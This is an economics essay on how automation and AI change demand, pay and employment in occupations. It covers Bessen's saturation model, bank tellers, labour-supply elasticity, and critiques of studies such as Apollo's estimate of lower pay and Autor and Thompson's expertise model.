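Demand can saturate in two ways. Buyers may have nearly all they want of a product at their present income, so they buy little more when its price falls. Or they may spend only a small part of any pay rise on it, even if its price stays the same. The income elasticity of demand measures how much demand responds to higher income.

Farming is the classic case of low income elasticity. In 1857 the statistician Ernst Engel found that richer households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food, which is now called Engel's law. As an invented example, suppose farm productivity rises by 2.5% in a year and everyone's pay by 1.5%. If labour is the only cost, food becomes about 1% cheaper relative to other goods. With a price elasticity of 0.3 and an income elasticity of 0.5, each person buys about 1.05% more food (0.3% because it is cheaper and 0.75% because pay has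 risen), so the farm work needed per person falls by about 1.45%. The number of farmers can still grow if the population grows by more than 1.45% a year, but farming's share of all jobs shrinks.

Economists class cloth as a necessity, with an income elasticity below 1, but Americans in the nineteenth century bought it as if it were a luxury, so Engel's law alone doesn't explain the history of cloth. Bessen concludes that the income elasticity also changes over time. In the simplest version of his model, it equals the price elasticity, because a 1% pay rise and a 1% price cut both reduce the working time needed to buy a yard of cloth by about 1%. He found no statistically significant difference between the two elasticities, but the estimate for cloth is so imprecise that it is compatible with an income effect anywhere from zero to twice the price effect.

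Bessen's price formula implies that rising incomes and falling prices contributed about equally to making cotton cloth affordable, although he argues that prices changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and GDP per person rose 30-fold. If pay also rose 30-fold, the formula implies that cloth became about 27 times cheaper after inflation. Bessen puts that fall at three orders of magnitude, which is closer to the fall in the price relative to wages. For steel, productivity rose 100-fold and GDP per person rose 17-fold, so rising incomes contributed more than falling prices.

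The distinction matters for services. In the RAND experiment, demand for medical care responded little to price, but rich countries spend a larger share of their income on medical care than poor ones do. A hospital that automates and lowers its prices may therefore gain few patients as a result, but still need more staff as the country gets richer.

### Evidence from services

Textiles, steel and cars show that employment can grow for a century under steady automation and then collapse, and that weakening demand can explain most of the reversal. We can't infer from them how close law or accounting is to peak employment. Bessen chose industries that had already passed their peaks, and he could count their output in yards, tons and vehicles, which is impossible for legal advice. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, writes that nothing guarantees AI will enter markets with a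 similar distribution of values.

Lighting is a useful test because researchers can measure the service itself rather than the candles or lamps that provide it. Fouquet and Pearson (2015), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, report that the price of lighting in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while total consumption rose 40,000-fold, partly because the population and incomes grew. They found that ε, as defined here, rose to 1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s and then fell rapidly in the twentieth century. The later fall fits Bessen's model, but the early rise does not, since with a fixed lognormal distribution ε should be highest at the start. One possible explanation is that gas and electricity created uses that candles had never served, which changed the distribution. Fouquet (2014), in *Long run demand for energy services*, found the same general pattern, with exceptions,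 across heating, passenger transport and lighting in the United Kingdom.

Bessen also compared the effects of computers across 227 American industries from 1984 to 2007. He assumed that industries using more computers had faster productivity growth, and that demand was closer to saturation in manufacturing than elsewhere. At average levels of use, computers were associated with job losses of about 3% a year in manufacturing and gains of about 1% a year in other industries, though the gains were not statistically significant. When he controlled for lasting differences between industries, the association was negative in both groups, but much more so in manufacturing. The evidence is stronger for a difference between the two groups than for the idea that computers create jobs in services.

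### Bank tellers before and after mobile banking

Bank tellers are the best-known example of a service occupation that survived automation, at least for a time. According to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026), a transaction cost a bank 27 cents at a cash machine and $1.07 at the counter. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13. Branches had become cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened 43% more of them in urban areas. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

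Oks calls this a classic case of the Jevons effect, but the growth in branches did not quite offset the loss of tellers per branch. At 20 tellers each, 100 branches employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, or 7% fewer. Cash machines also did not cause all of that growth, because deregulation let banks open more branches, as the economist David Autor notes in a passage that Oks quotes. Nationally, teller employment was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, according to Schickling (2026), an economist at the investment company Vanguard.

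The share of customers who mainly used branches then fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025, according to surveys that Schickling cites. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan report in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. Banks were most likely to close branches where customers shopped around for interest rates, because such customers also tend to be comfortable with banking apps.

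The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page reports 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, including part-time jobs, and projects a 13% fall by 2035. The bureau expects better cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers per branch again. In the 1990s, banks opened enough new branches to offset most of that reduction, but now the number of branches is falling too.

The late phase looks like the fall in Bessen's model but has a different cause. Bank customers still had payments to make and cheques to deposit, but they found a substitute for visiting the branch. Bessen assumes that no such substitute appears or improves quickly. For lawyers and accountants, the equivalent would be clients who take their questions straight to an AI system. Unlike a tool that makes lawyers faster, such a system reduces demand for lawyers at every price.

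Schickling argues that AI is still closer to the cash machine than to mobile banking, because employment in the most exposed occupations has generally kept pace with employment elsewhere. The comparison describes the present reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to the future, because teller employment also looked stable in 2010.

### What limits demand for a service, and what extends it

Alfred Marshall wrote in *Principles of Economics* that human wants are endless in variety, but "there is a limit to each separate want". This answers the common objection that cheaper services will always find buyers because human wants have no limit. People who had enough clothes still wanted cars, and later foreign holidays. Total demand may well grow without end, but this doesn't help weavers unless they can move to the industries where people now spend their money.

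Demand for many services, as with the yearly tax return, is limited by how often people need them. A hospital can treat only as many broken legs as people break. The limit is less firm for company disputes, because cheap legal drafting may encourage people to make claims they would once have dropped, which the other side then has to answer.

The time buyers must spend on a purchase also limits how much demand grows as prices fall. Suppose a client pays $500 for a contract and spends five hours explaining, reading and negotiating it, and that the client's time is worth $100 an hour. The full cost is $1,000, and the fee is half of it. If a 1% fall in the full cost raises orders by 2%, a 1% fall in the fee raises them by only 1%. Once the fee has fallen to $100, it is a sixth of the full cost, and ε with respect to the fee is about 0.33. Demand then responds little to further cuts in the fee,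 even though clients would sign many more contracts if each took less of their time.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) applies similar reasoning to organisations that use AI to evaluate work or decisions. When evaluation gets cheaper, an organisation may not use much more of it if it has little unmet need, if extra evaluations are worth little, or if checking and integrating the results costs more than running the AI, since the relevant price is the total cost of a usable evaluation.

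By contrast, Bessen expects demand to be elastic where a technology serves large unmet needs among people with varied uses for it. People who now go without legal advice or medical tests because of the cost are at the top of the illustrative table, where few people buy and a price cut brings in proportionally many more buyers. Companies that already have lawyers on staff are nearer the bottom. Angelo's doubt about whether professionals already meet most of the demand amounts to uncertainty about which row a service is in.

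Better quality runs into the same limit as a lower price. If the service in the illustration becomes worth twice as much to everyone, with price and work per unit unchanged, employment rises 2.4-fold when 16% of people are already buying it, but only 13% when 84% are. A new variety, such as a yearly check of all the contracts a company has signed, can avoid this limit because it has its own demand curve and may start where demand is elastic. Bessen observes that past predictions of technological unemployment reliably missed major new applications of this kind.

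Employment also starts to fall sooner when productivity grows faster. In the illustration, employment rises until the log price has fallen from 2 to about 0.3. That takes 57 years, longer than most working lives, if productivity grows 3% a year, roughly the rate in cotton textiles, but only nine years if it grows 20% a year. Bessen limits his analysis of AI to the next 10 or 20 years, partly because demand for the financial and health services that are hiring today could be saturated after that.

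## Whether a fall in demand for an occupation lowers its pay or its headcount

The calculations so far held the wage fixed, so when employers wanted 10% fewer drafters, 10% of drafters lost their jobs. Usually pay falls too. If 100 drafters compete for 90 jobs, employers can offer less. At the lower rate they hire a few more people than they had planned, and some drafters leave for other work. The split between lower pay and fewer jobs depends largely on how readily people enter and leave the occupation. Economists measure this as the elasticity of labour supply to an occupation (θ), the percentage change in the number of people in it when its pay changes by 1%.

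### How a change in demand divides between pay and jobs

Let D be the percentage change in the number of workers that employers want at the old wage. Let δ be the wage elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employers reduce their workforce when pay rises by 1%. If pay changes by w%, the number of workers that employers want changes by (D − δw)%, and the number of people willing to do the job changes by θw%. Pay settles where the two are equal:

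θw = D − δw

Solving for w gives

change in pay = D / (θ + δ)

change in employment = θD / (θ + δ)

The table uses a δ of 1.

| θ | Pay after a 10% fall in demand | Jobs after a 10% fall | Pay after a 10% rise in demand | Jobs after a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.7% | −3.3% | +6.7% | +3.3% |
| 1 | −5% | −5% | +5% | +5% |
| 4 | −2% | −8% | +2% | +8% |

The right-hand columns apply to the optimistic case, in which cheaper output attracts so many buyers that an industry needs more workers. When demand for delivery drivers rises, new drivers start within weeks, so employment grows and pay hardly changes. Hospitals that need more anaesthetists compete for the same few people for years, so the extra demand mostly raises anaesthetists' pay.

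The earlier formulas give both D and δ if an industry employs a single occupation. With a labour share of 0.6 and σ and ε both equal to 0.5, a tool that raises labour productivity by 10% cuts employment by about 5% at a fixed wage, so D is −5. The Hicks-Marshall sum sε + (1 − s)σ gives a δ of 0.5. If θ is 0.5, pay falls by 5% and employment by 2.5%. If θ is 4, pay falls by about 1% and employment by more than 4%.

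A steep fall in headcount can hurt workers less than a steep fall in pay. The losses in pay and jobs add up to 10% in every row of the table, because when δ is 1 the occupation's total earnings fall by the same amount whatever θ is. But people who choose to leave prefer their alternative to staying at the lower pay, so they lose less than those who stay. Nobody loses much more than 2% when θ is 4, whereas most people stay and lose 6.7% when θ is 0.5.

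This reasoning fails when pay can't fall. A union contract or a minimum wage may rule out a cut, and many employers avoid cutting pay because it demoralises the staff they keep. Employers then fill 10% fewer jobs at the old wage, and some people willing to work at that wage can't find a position. In the data this looks like a very high θ, since pay is stable and headcount falls by almost the whole of D. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what happened to the workers who are no longer employed in the occupation.

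### What determines θ

Training time is the most obvious influence on θ. A call-centre worker can learn hotel reception in a few weeks, while a drafter who wants to become a nurse needs years of study and an income in the meantime. Licensing keeps newcomers out when demand rises but doesn't stop licence holders from leaving when demand falls, so θ can be lower for a rise in demand than for a fall. Licensed workers who stay in a shrinking profession usually do so because their next-best job pays far less.

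That gap depends on how much of a person's skill is useful elsewhere. Contract drafters who are good with clients can move into sales or property management at similar pay, whereas someone whose one asset is a thorough knowledge of lease clauses starts again at the bottom. Age matters because a 28-year-old has decades in which to recover the cost of retraining and a 58-year-old has only a few years. The older worker may put up with a pay cut or retire early. (Retirement raises θ too, since it reduces the number of people in the occupation.)

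θ also depends on how narrowly we define the occupation. Lawyers who draft leases can switch to employment contracts within months, so θ is high for lease lawyers and much lower for lawyers as a whole.

θ grows with time. Suppose that 5% of an occupation's workers retire or leave every year for reasons unrelated to pay. If young people choose other careers and nobody replaces these workers, the occupation is 5% smaller after one year and 40% smaller after ten, without any layoffs. An occupation might start in the first row of the table and end in the last, so that pay drops by 6.7% at first and then recovers to 2% below its old level, while the loss of jobs grows from 3.3% to 8%. δ also grows, because employers need time to reorganise work around cheaper labour. If employers avoid pay cuts, hiring stops first and inflation erodes pay later.

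### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs shows a large change in employment and almost none in pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll processor ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, divided them into five groups, and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

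Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the less exposed occupations it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). Experienced workers show no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers. Young workers' rate of leaving or losing a job fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere.

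Base pay, by contrast, followed much the same path in exposed and unexposed occupations. Average pay can rise because firms stop hiring low-paid juniors, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. The main gap in the data is that base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of earnings in many exposed occupations.

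Under the formula, fewer jobs at unchanged pay means either that young people move easily to other occupations (a high θ) or that employers kept pay fixed and rationed jobs. A high θ is plausible for 23-year-olds, who have little invested in any trade. But if young people who could not get jobs in exposed occupations had moved into other occupations, youth employment in those other occupations should have grown unusually fast. It grew by about 10%, within the range of 5% to 16% across all age groups. Total youth employment fell by about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew. This points towards rationing, although some of the missing workers may be at university or at small and new firms, which the data cover poorly. The paper also mentions slow-moving wages as a possible explanation for the flat pay.

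The paper presents its findings as descriptive and does not claim that AI caused the gap. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. The lower figure is the better guide to AI's effect if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt graduates generally. But if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

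The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. The researchers estimate that the relative position of these occupations has fallen by 30 points since its peak in 2020. Of that fall, 13 points reversed the boom and the rest came after late 2022. Government survey data show a much smaller gap than the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind by about 2 points in the government data, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The ADP firms are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations.

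AI remains a serious possible cause of the fall in young workers' employment. Their employment fell in occupations where people use the AI system Claude mainly to hand over whole tasks, but not consistently in those where people use it as an assistant. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. However, a different study, by Lambert and Schindler, found that much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappears after adjusting for remote work.

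### Studies that find little change in pay or jobs

Danish records allow a more direct comparison, between workers who use AI chatbots and workers who don't. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, to official data on their earnings and hours. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not. Neither earnings nor hours changed significantly, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%.

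Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Under Bessen's basic rule with an ε of 0.5, that would reduce demand for labour by only about 1.5%, so any resulting fall in pay or jobs would be small. Comparing users with non-users also can't detect a fall in pay across a whole occupation. If AI lowers the going rate for all accountants, the difference between the two groups stays at zero. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

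In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at the Yale Budget Lab compared changes in the mix of occupations across the American workforce since late 2022 with changes after the arrival of office computers and the internet. The mix had shifted only slightly faster than in those periods, and the share of workers in highly exposed occupations had remained steady. The analysis covers jobs but not pay. It uses the Current Population Survey of about 60,000 households, which includes too few young people in any one occupation to confirm or refute the ADP results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same survey and found mostly noise.

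Economists at the Dallas Fed found almost no relationship between an occupation's AI exposure and its wage growth since 2022, even though employment had declined in exposed sectors. They reasoned that if AI were simply automating jobs, both pay and employment should have fallen. But under the formula, a fall in demand can reduce employment with little or no effect on pay. With a θ of 4, a 10% fall in demand lowers pay by just 2%, which is easy to miss among hundreds of occupations, and rigid pay would not fall at all.

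A Vanguard note described by Fortune (2025) found that the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI had faster job growth and real wage growth than other occupations. The Donut's *AI is actually good for human careers, new research shows* (2025) puts real wage growth at 3.8% in exposed occupations and 0.7% elsewhere, and job growth at 1.7% in exposed occupations and 0.8% elsewhere. Vanguard concluded that AI mostly makes these workers more productive. Rising pay and employment together suggest growing demand, but the occupations range from data analysis to customer support, so the cause could be anything that favoured office work in those two years.

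### Apollo's estimate of lower pay

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), published by Apollo in July 2026, gives an estimate in the other direction. Edlich and Slok matched official data on pay and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 with records of how people use Claude. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if people were using Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Eleven occupations qualified, including computer programmers, customer service representatives, data entry keyers and financial analysts. Together they employ 5.8 million people, about 3.7% of the workforce.

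The difference-in-differences method compares the change in pay after 2023 in the exposed occupations with the change in the others. Real pay in the exposed occupations fell 6.7% relative to the rest, with no statistically significant difference in employment. Edlich and Slok infer that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff, at a cost to workers of $28 billion a year.

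The estimated fall in jobs is 6.4%, nearly as large as the estimated fall in pay. It is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that employment was unaffected, because the true change could be anywhere from about −23% to +11%. In the formula, θ is the change in jobs divided by the change in pay. Even if we accept the pay figure, the employment estimate is compatible with a θ from zero to about 3.5, which covers nearly the whole range from an adjustment entirely in pay to one mostly in jobs.

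The 6.7% pay figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. When Edlich and Slok lower the threshold for high exposure from half of the tasks to 40%, the effect shrinks to −1.9%. When they raise it to 60%, the effect is −1.7% and no longer statistically significant. They describe the 6.7% as lying between these two results, but it is larger than both. Their appendix lists the change in real pay from 2022 to 2024 for each occupation. A simple average gives −0.9% for the eleven exposed occupations and +0.4% for the other 310, a gap of 1.3 points. The rest of the 6.7% would have to come from 2025 or from changes before 2022, when hardly anyone used such systems.

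A breakdown by type of work suggests a possible explanation. It includes an estimate for blue-collar occupations, but none of the eleven exposed occupations is blue-collar, so the estimate can't have come from comparing exposed with unexposed occupations. The regressions may instead have used the exposure score, which runs from 0 to 1. The 6.7% would then be the difference between an occupation in which nobody uses AI and one in which people use it for every task. The eleven occupations have an average score of 0.63 and the others about 0.16, so the gap between the two groups would be roughly 3%. The same problem affects the paper's most dramatic estimate, a 24.3% loss for service workers. Medical transcriptionists are the only one of the eleven officially classified as a service occupation, and their real pay fell by 1.5% between 2022 and 2024.

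The wage survey is another weak point. In his newsletter *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) discusses how it should be used in research on AI exposure and pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics designed the survey to describe pay at one point in time. Each year's figures combine six half-yearly samples from a three-year period, and the bureau adjusts the older answers for wage growth in broad groups of occupations. Five of the six samples behind the 2023 figures date from before the release of ChatGPT, as do three of the six behind the 2024 figures. A sudden drop in programmers' pay would therefore show up late and only in part, while the unusual pay rises of 2021 and 2022 still affect the figures for the years that Edlich and Slok treat as the AI period.

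Apollo manages investments and, as its paper discloses, may hold positions that its research affects. Vanguard has similar interests and reached the opposite conclusion, so the commercial motive does little to show which is right. The small number of occupations in Apollo's paper and the paper's internal inconsistencies are more serious reasons for caution.

### Replies from other economists

In September 2026 CNBC asked several economists about the Apollo paper. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised CNBC's report in *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026). Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, accepted that AI can reduce demand for some jobs and put pressure on pay, but he considered Apollo's sample too small to be convincing. According to the summary, technology firms had also over-hired earlier, and demand for programmers cooled as they corrected this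 after the pandemic. That could have slowed growth in both programmers' pay and their employment even without AI.

Zipperer has long doubted that technology explains weak pay. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame excess employer power instead. A low θ is one source of such power, because an employer whose staff can't easily move to other jobs can hold back raises even if demand for their work hasn't fallen. Technology and employer power can also hold down pay together. Phil Camporeale of JPMorgan told Axios (*AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, 2026) that workers in exposed sectors are more desperate to keep their jobs and no longer ask for the raises they used to get. If so, fear of AI could slow pay growth before AI has replaced any workers.

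Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has had a substantial effect on pay in any industry or group of workers, according to 凤凰网. He argues that many occupations have barely begun to use specialised AI tools and that some estimates of displacement are probably too high. But he finds the evidence on entry-level jobs increasingly persuasive. He expects AI eventually to affect pay more than employment in the United States, because the labour market is fluid and the safety net is weak, so people who can't afford to be out of work take whatever job they can get, whatever it pays. His prediction is about employment in the whole country. In a single occupation, a fluid labour market should instead shift more of the loss from pay to headcount, because workers can change occupation more easily.

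David Autor, also at MIT, objects to using exposure as a predictor at all, because the effect on pay depends on whether a machine takes over the expert part of a job or the routine part. Some examples in Apollo's appendix support him. A change in demand alone moves pay and jobs in the same direction, as it may have done for computer programmers, whose employment fell 17.2% and real pay 6.1% between 2022 and 2024. But the number of data entry keyers fell 14% while their real pay rose 3.2%, and customer service representatives also had fewer jobs and higher pay. Either the people who left were the lowest paid, or the remaining work had become more valuable.

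### Why a pay gap does not show that pay fell

Even a perfectly measured gap of 6.7% would not show that anyone's pay had fallen. Difference-in-differences removes changes shared by all occupations, leaving only the difference between the two groups. The invented cases in the table below would all produce the same estimate. The last column assumes that exposed occupations make up 3.7% of the workforce, as in the Apollo paper, and that both groups started with the same average pay.

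| Real pay in exposed occupations | Real pay in other occupations | Gap | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.7% | no change | 6.7 points | −0.2% |
| −2.0% | +4.7% | 6.7 points | +4.5% |
| +1.0% | +7.7% | 6.7 points | +7.5% |

AI probably raised pay in the comparison group. Axios points out that building data centres has raised demand for electricians and building workers, whose occupations have low exposure. Zipperer described another route, in which cheaper software leaves businesses with more money to spend on other people's work. Both routes widen the gap by raising pay in the less exposed occupations. The estimate of $28 billion in lost income assumes that, without AI, pay in the exposed occupations would have kept pace with pay in the others. It therefore wrongly counts any part of the gap that comes from electricians' raises as lost income.

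A comparison between occupations can also understate the loss. Programmers who move into technical sales or teaching add to the supply of labour in those occupations and hold down pay there. Both groups are then worse off, so the gap between them is smaller than the loss. The easier it is to change occupation, the more the loss spreads and the less of it shows up in the comparison.

Apollo's appendix includes changes in real pay, the measure that matters to workers. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay rose in four of the eleven exposed occupations. These four include customer service, by far the largest, and employ more than 60% of the workers whom Edlich and Slok describe as affected. Weighted by the number of workers, real pay across the eleven occupations rose by about 0.8%. That is weak growth for two years, and programmers did much worse, but there was no general fall in pay.

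The average wage depends on how many people work in each occupation as well as on what each occupation pays. If a drafter on $50 an hour leaves for a hotel job at $20, pay in both occupations can stay the same while the average wage falls. A study of pay within occupations would miss this loss, because the former drafter's earnings no longer count towards drafters' pay. 凤凰网 reports that high-paying industries such as technology and professional services have been shedding workers, while hotels, restaurants and health care have done most of the hiring.

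## How the tasks that are automated change the pay for those that remain

A fall in demand lowers pay, employment or both. It can't by itself explain data entry keyers and customer service representatives, whose numbers fell between 2022 and 2024 while their real pay rose. David Autor's explanation is that automation also changes who is able to do a job. The formula for pay and jobs needs one more term to allow for this. Let S be the percentage change in the number of people able and willing to do the job at the old wage. Pay now settles where

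S + θw = D − δw

which gives

change in pay = (D − S) / (θ + δ)

change in employment = (θD + δS) / (θ + δ)

The table sets both elasticities to 1.

| Change in demand (D) | Change in qualified workers (S) | Pay | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | none | −5% | −5% |
| none | −10% | +5% | −5% |
| none | +10% | −5% | +5% |
| −10% | −10% | no change | −10% |
| −10% | +10% | −10% | no change |

Unlike a change in demand, a change in the number of qualified people moves pay and jobs in opposite directions. The last row shows the case of standardised work. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2026), in *Tasks at Work*, note that who performs a task depends partly on whether it is standardised enough for unskilled workers to do it. Suppose the contract firm replaces its open-ended client interviews with a fixed script. Interviews get shorter, so the firm wants fewer interviewers, but many more people can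 now do the work. Pay falls by 10% while the headcount stays the same, so employment data alone would show no change.

### A model in which expertise keeps newcomers out

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models every occupation as a combination of generic tasks, which anyone can do, and expert tasks of increasing difficulty. Workers can do any task up to their own level of expertise and none above it. They must do every task in the job that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation.

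Machines take over the expert tasks from easiest to hardest. As long as they do only the easier part of a job, its workers produce more per hour and no one new qualifies, so pay rises. Once machines take over the hardest task as well, anyone can do what is left. Newcomers arrive, employment jumps, and pay drops at once to the level of other work that needs no expertise. Employment then declines slowly as machines open up other occupations in which workers are more productive.

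The effect on contract drafters therefore depends largely on which part of the job the software does. If it formats documents and fills in names, the drafter spends more time on difficult clauses, and only people who understand those clauses can do the job. If it chooses the clauses, anyone who is good with clients can apply.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the remaining tasks stay together in one job. If the firm could give the interviews to a receptionist and all the difficult clauses to one lawyer, the hardest task would no longer keep people out of the rest of the work. The second is that demand for each occupation's output is elastic. If demand were saturated, automating the simple tasks could lower experts' pay too.

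### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. For accounting clerks, this was mostly basic bookkeeping, and the work that remained was solving problems that require training. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and still had to count, stock and weigh goods.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
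|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the fall in accounting clerks as 32%, presumably from unrounded data. The other percentages match.

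Average real pay across all occupations rose by about 25% over the same period, judging by the paper's figures per decade. Relative to that average, accounting clerks gained only about 10% and inventory clerks lost about 30%. Part of the accounting clerks' gain may also be unrelated to their tasks, because most bookkeepers are women, and women's pay grew about twice as fast as men's in these data.

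The number of accounting clerks fell, which the model does not predict. In the model, an occupation that still needs its experts keeps the same number of workers and shrinks only relative to occupations that have opened up to less expert workers. Autor and Thompson accept that saturated demand for the clerks' work is a plausible alternative explanation for the fall.

### Measuring expertise from word frequencies

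To test the model on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that didn't rely on pay, so they based one on the vocabulary of official job descriptions. Specialists use words that are rare in ordinary English and occur mostly in one field, such as "conduit" among electricians. Autor and Thompson took each word's score for rarity and specialisation from a guide to word frequencies in American school and college texts. A task's expertise is the average score of the words that describe it, and an occupation's expertise is the average over its tasks.

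The method misjudges the expertise in some work. "Mop" is rare in textbooks, which makes it look like an expert word, so the researchers corrected the scores with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. Executives' work looks inexpert because descriptions of it are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Still, the measure predicts pay well. In 2018, occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 17% more than others whose workers had similar education.

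Autor and Thompson then compared the task descriptions of 1977 with those of 2018 to find out which tasks had disappeared. They used a language model to match tasks that had the same meaning but different wording. A 1977 task without a close match in 2018 counted as removed, and a 2018 task without a close match in 1977 counted as new. File clerks, for example, no longer punched data onto cards but still sorted incoming documents.

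Across 303 occupations, a rise in expertise of 0.1 standard deviations over a decade was associated with about 1.8% higher pay and 5% lower employment, relative to other occupations. A 10% increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 3.3% higher pay and 14% higher employment. The number of tasks therefore acts like D in the formula, and a rise in expertise acts like a fall in S. Neither change is the main reason some occupations did better than others. Changes in expertise alone account for less than 4% of the variation in pay growth and just over 2% of the variation in employment growth.

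Changes in pay may also cause occupations to change their tasks, so Autor and Thompson ran a test based on the tasks each occupation had in 1977. They calculated how much expertise each occupation would lose or gain if all its routine tasks disappeared. Pay later rose where this calculation predicted a gain in expertise and fell where it predicted a loss. The employment results are much less robust. The estimated effect is close to zero in the full sample and becomes large and statistically significant only if the sample excludes telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators.

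They are left out because the model assumes some human work always remains, whereas machines (and imports) eliminated most of the work in these four. That is fair for a test of the model, but it means the employment result applies to occupations that automation changes rather than mostly eliminates. People who worry about AI often have in mind the second kind, such as the telephone operator.

The data also follow occupations rather than people, so Autor and Thompson could not reliably separate raises for those who stayed from the rise in average pay when the least qualified leave. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) uses administrative records that follow individual workers, and finds that labour-saving technologies reduce the earnings of exposed workers of all ages, in both blue-collar and white-collar jobs. A 39% rise in the pay of accounting clerks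 is therefore compatible with heavy losses for many people who were accounting clerks in 1980.

### Workers with different strengths in the same job

In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) give each worker a separate skill level in every task. This allows for a drafter who writes well but is poor with clients, whom a single scale of expertise leaves out. As in Autor and Thompson's model, a job's tasks stay together. When a machine takes over one of them, workers spend the freed time on the others.

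Suppose a contract drafter spends half the time drafting and half with clients, and hourly pay is the average of what an hour of each is worth. The table compares two drafters with an estate agent who could earn $45 an hour elsewhere. Software then takes over the drafting at almost no cost, and the value of client work stays the same.

| | Value of an hour of drafting | Value of an hour with clients | Pay as a drafter before | Pay as a drafter after |
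|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter who is better at writing | $60 | $40 | $50 | $40 |
| Drafter who is better with clients | $40 | $60 | $50 | $60 |
| Estate agent | $25 | $60 | $42.50 | $60 |

The estate agent, who previously chose not to join the firm, now joins and earns 33% more. The drafter who is better with clients stays and earns 20% more. If the other drafter can earn $42 in a different job, that drafter leaves and earns 16% less. Average pay at the firm has risen from $50 to $60, although one of its two original employees is worse off.

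Freund and Mann find the same pattern on a larger scale. They grouped about 19,000 tasks into 38 types, had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each type, and inferred workers' skills from the jobs and pay recorded in a long-running survey of Americans. *How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay, 2026) describes how they then simulated AI taking over all processing and analysis of records. In the simulation, average pay rises in the most exposed occupations, mostly because different people do the work. Workers who had chosen office jobs because they were good with records leave and end up worse off. Their colleagues who are better at dealing with customers stay and gain, and people who move in from other occupations gain the most.

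These are projections, and the size of the gains depends on Freund and Mann's assumption that the price of each occupation's output stays fixed, which they make to isolate the effect of changing tasks. If many estate agents became drafters, the price of a contract would fall and reduce the $60. Freund (2026) describes a newer version of the model that covers the whole economy, so that prices can adjust. The conclusion that workers in one occupation fare differently doesn't depend on fixed prices, only on people differing in what they are good at and firms being unable to split the job easily. Studies that compare average pay in exposed and unexposed occupations, such as Apollo's, miss these differences.

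### When AI makes a task easier

AI can also reduce the skill a task requires while leaving the task with the worker. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) call this simplification in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. In their model, augmentation multiplies everyone's output by the same factor, whereas simplification helps less skilled workers more. A novice may gain a great deal if AI lets them write a passable contract, while an expert who could already write a good one gains little.

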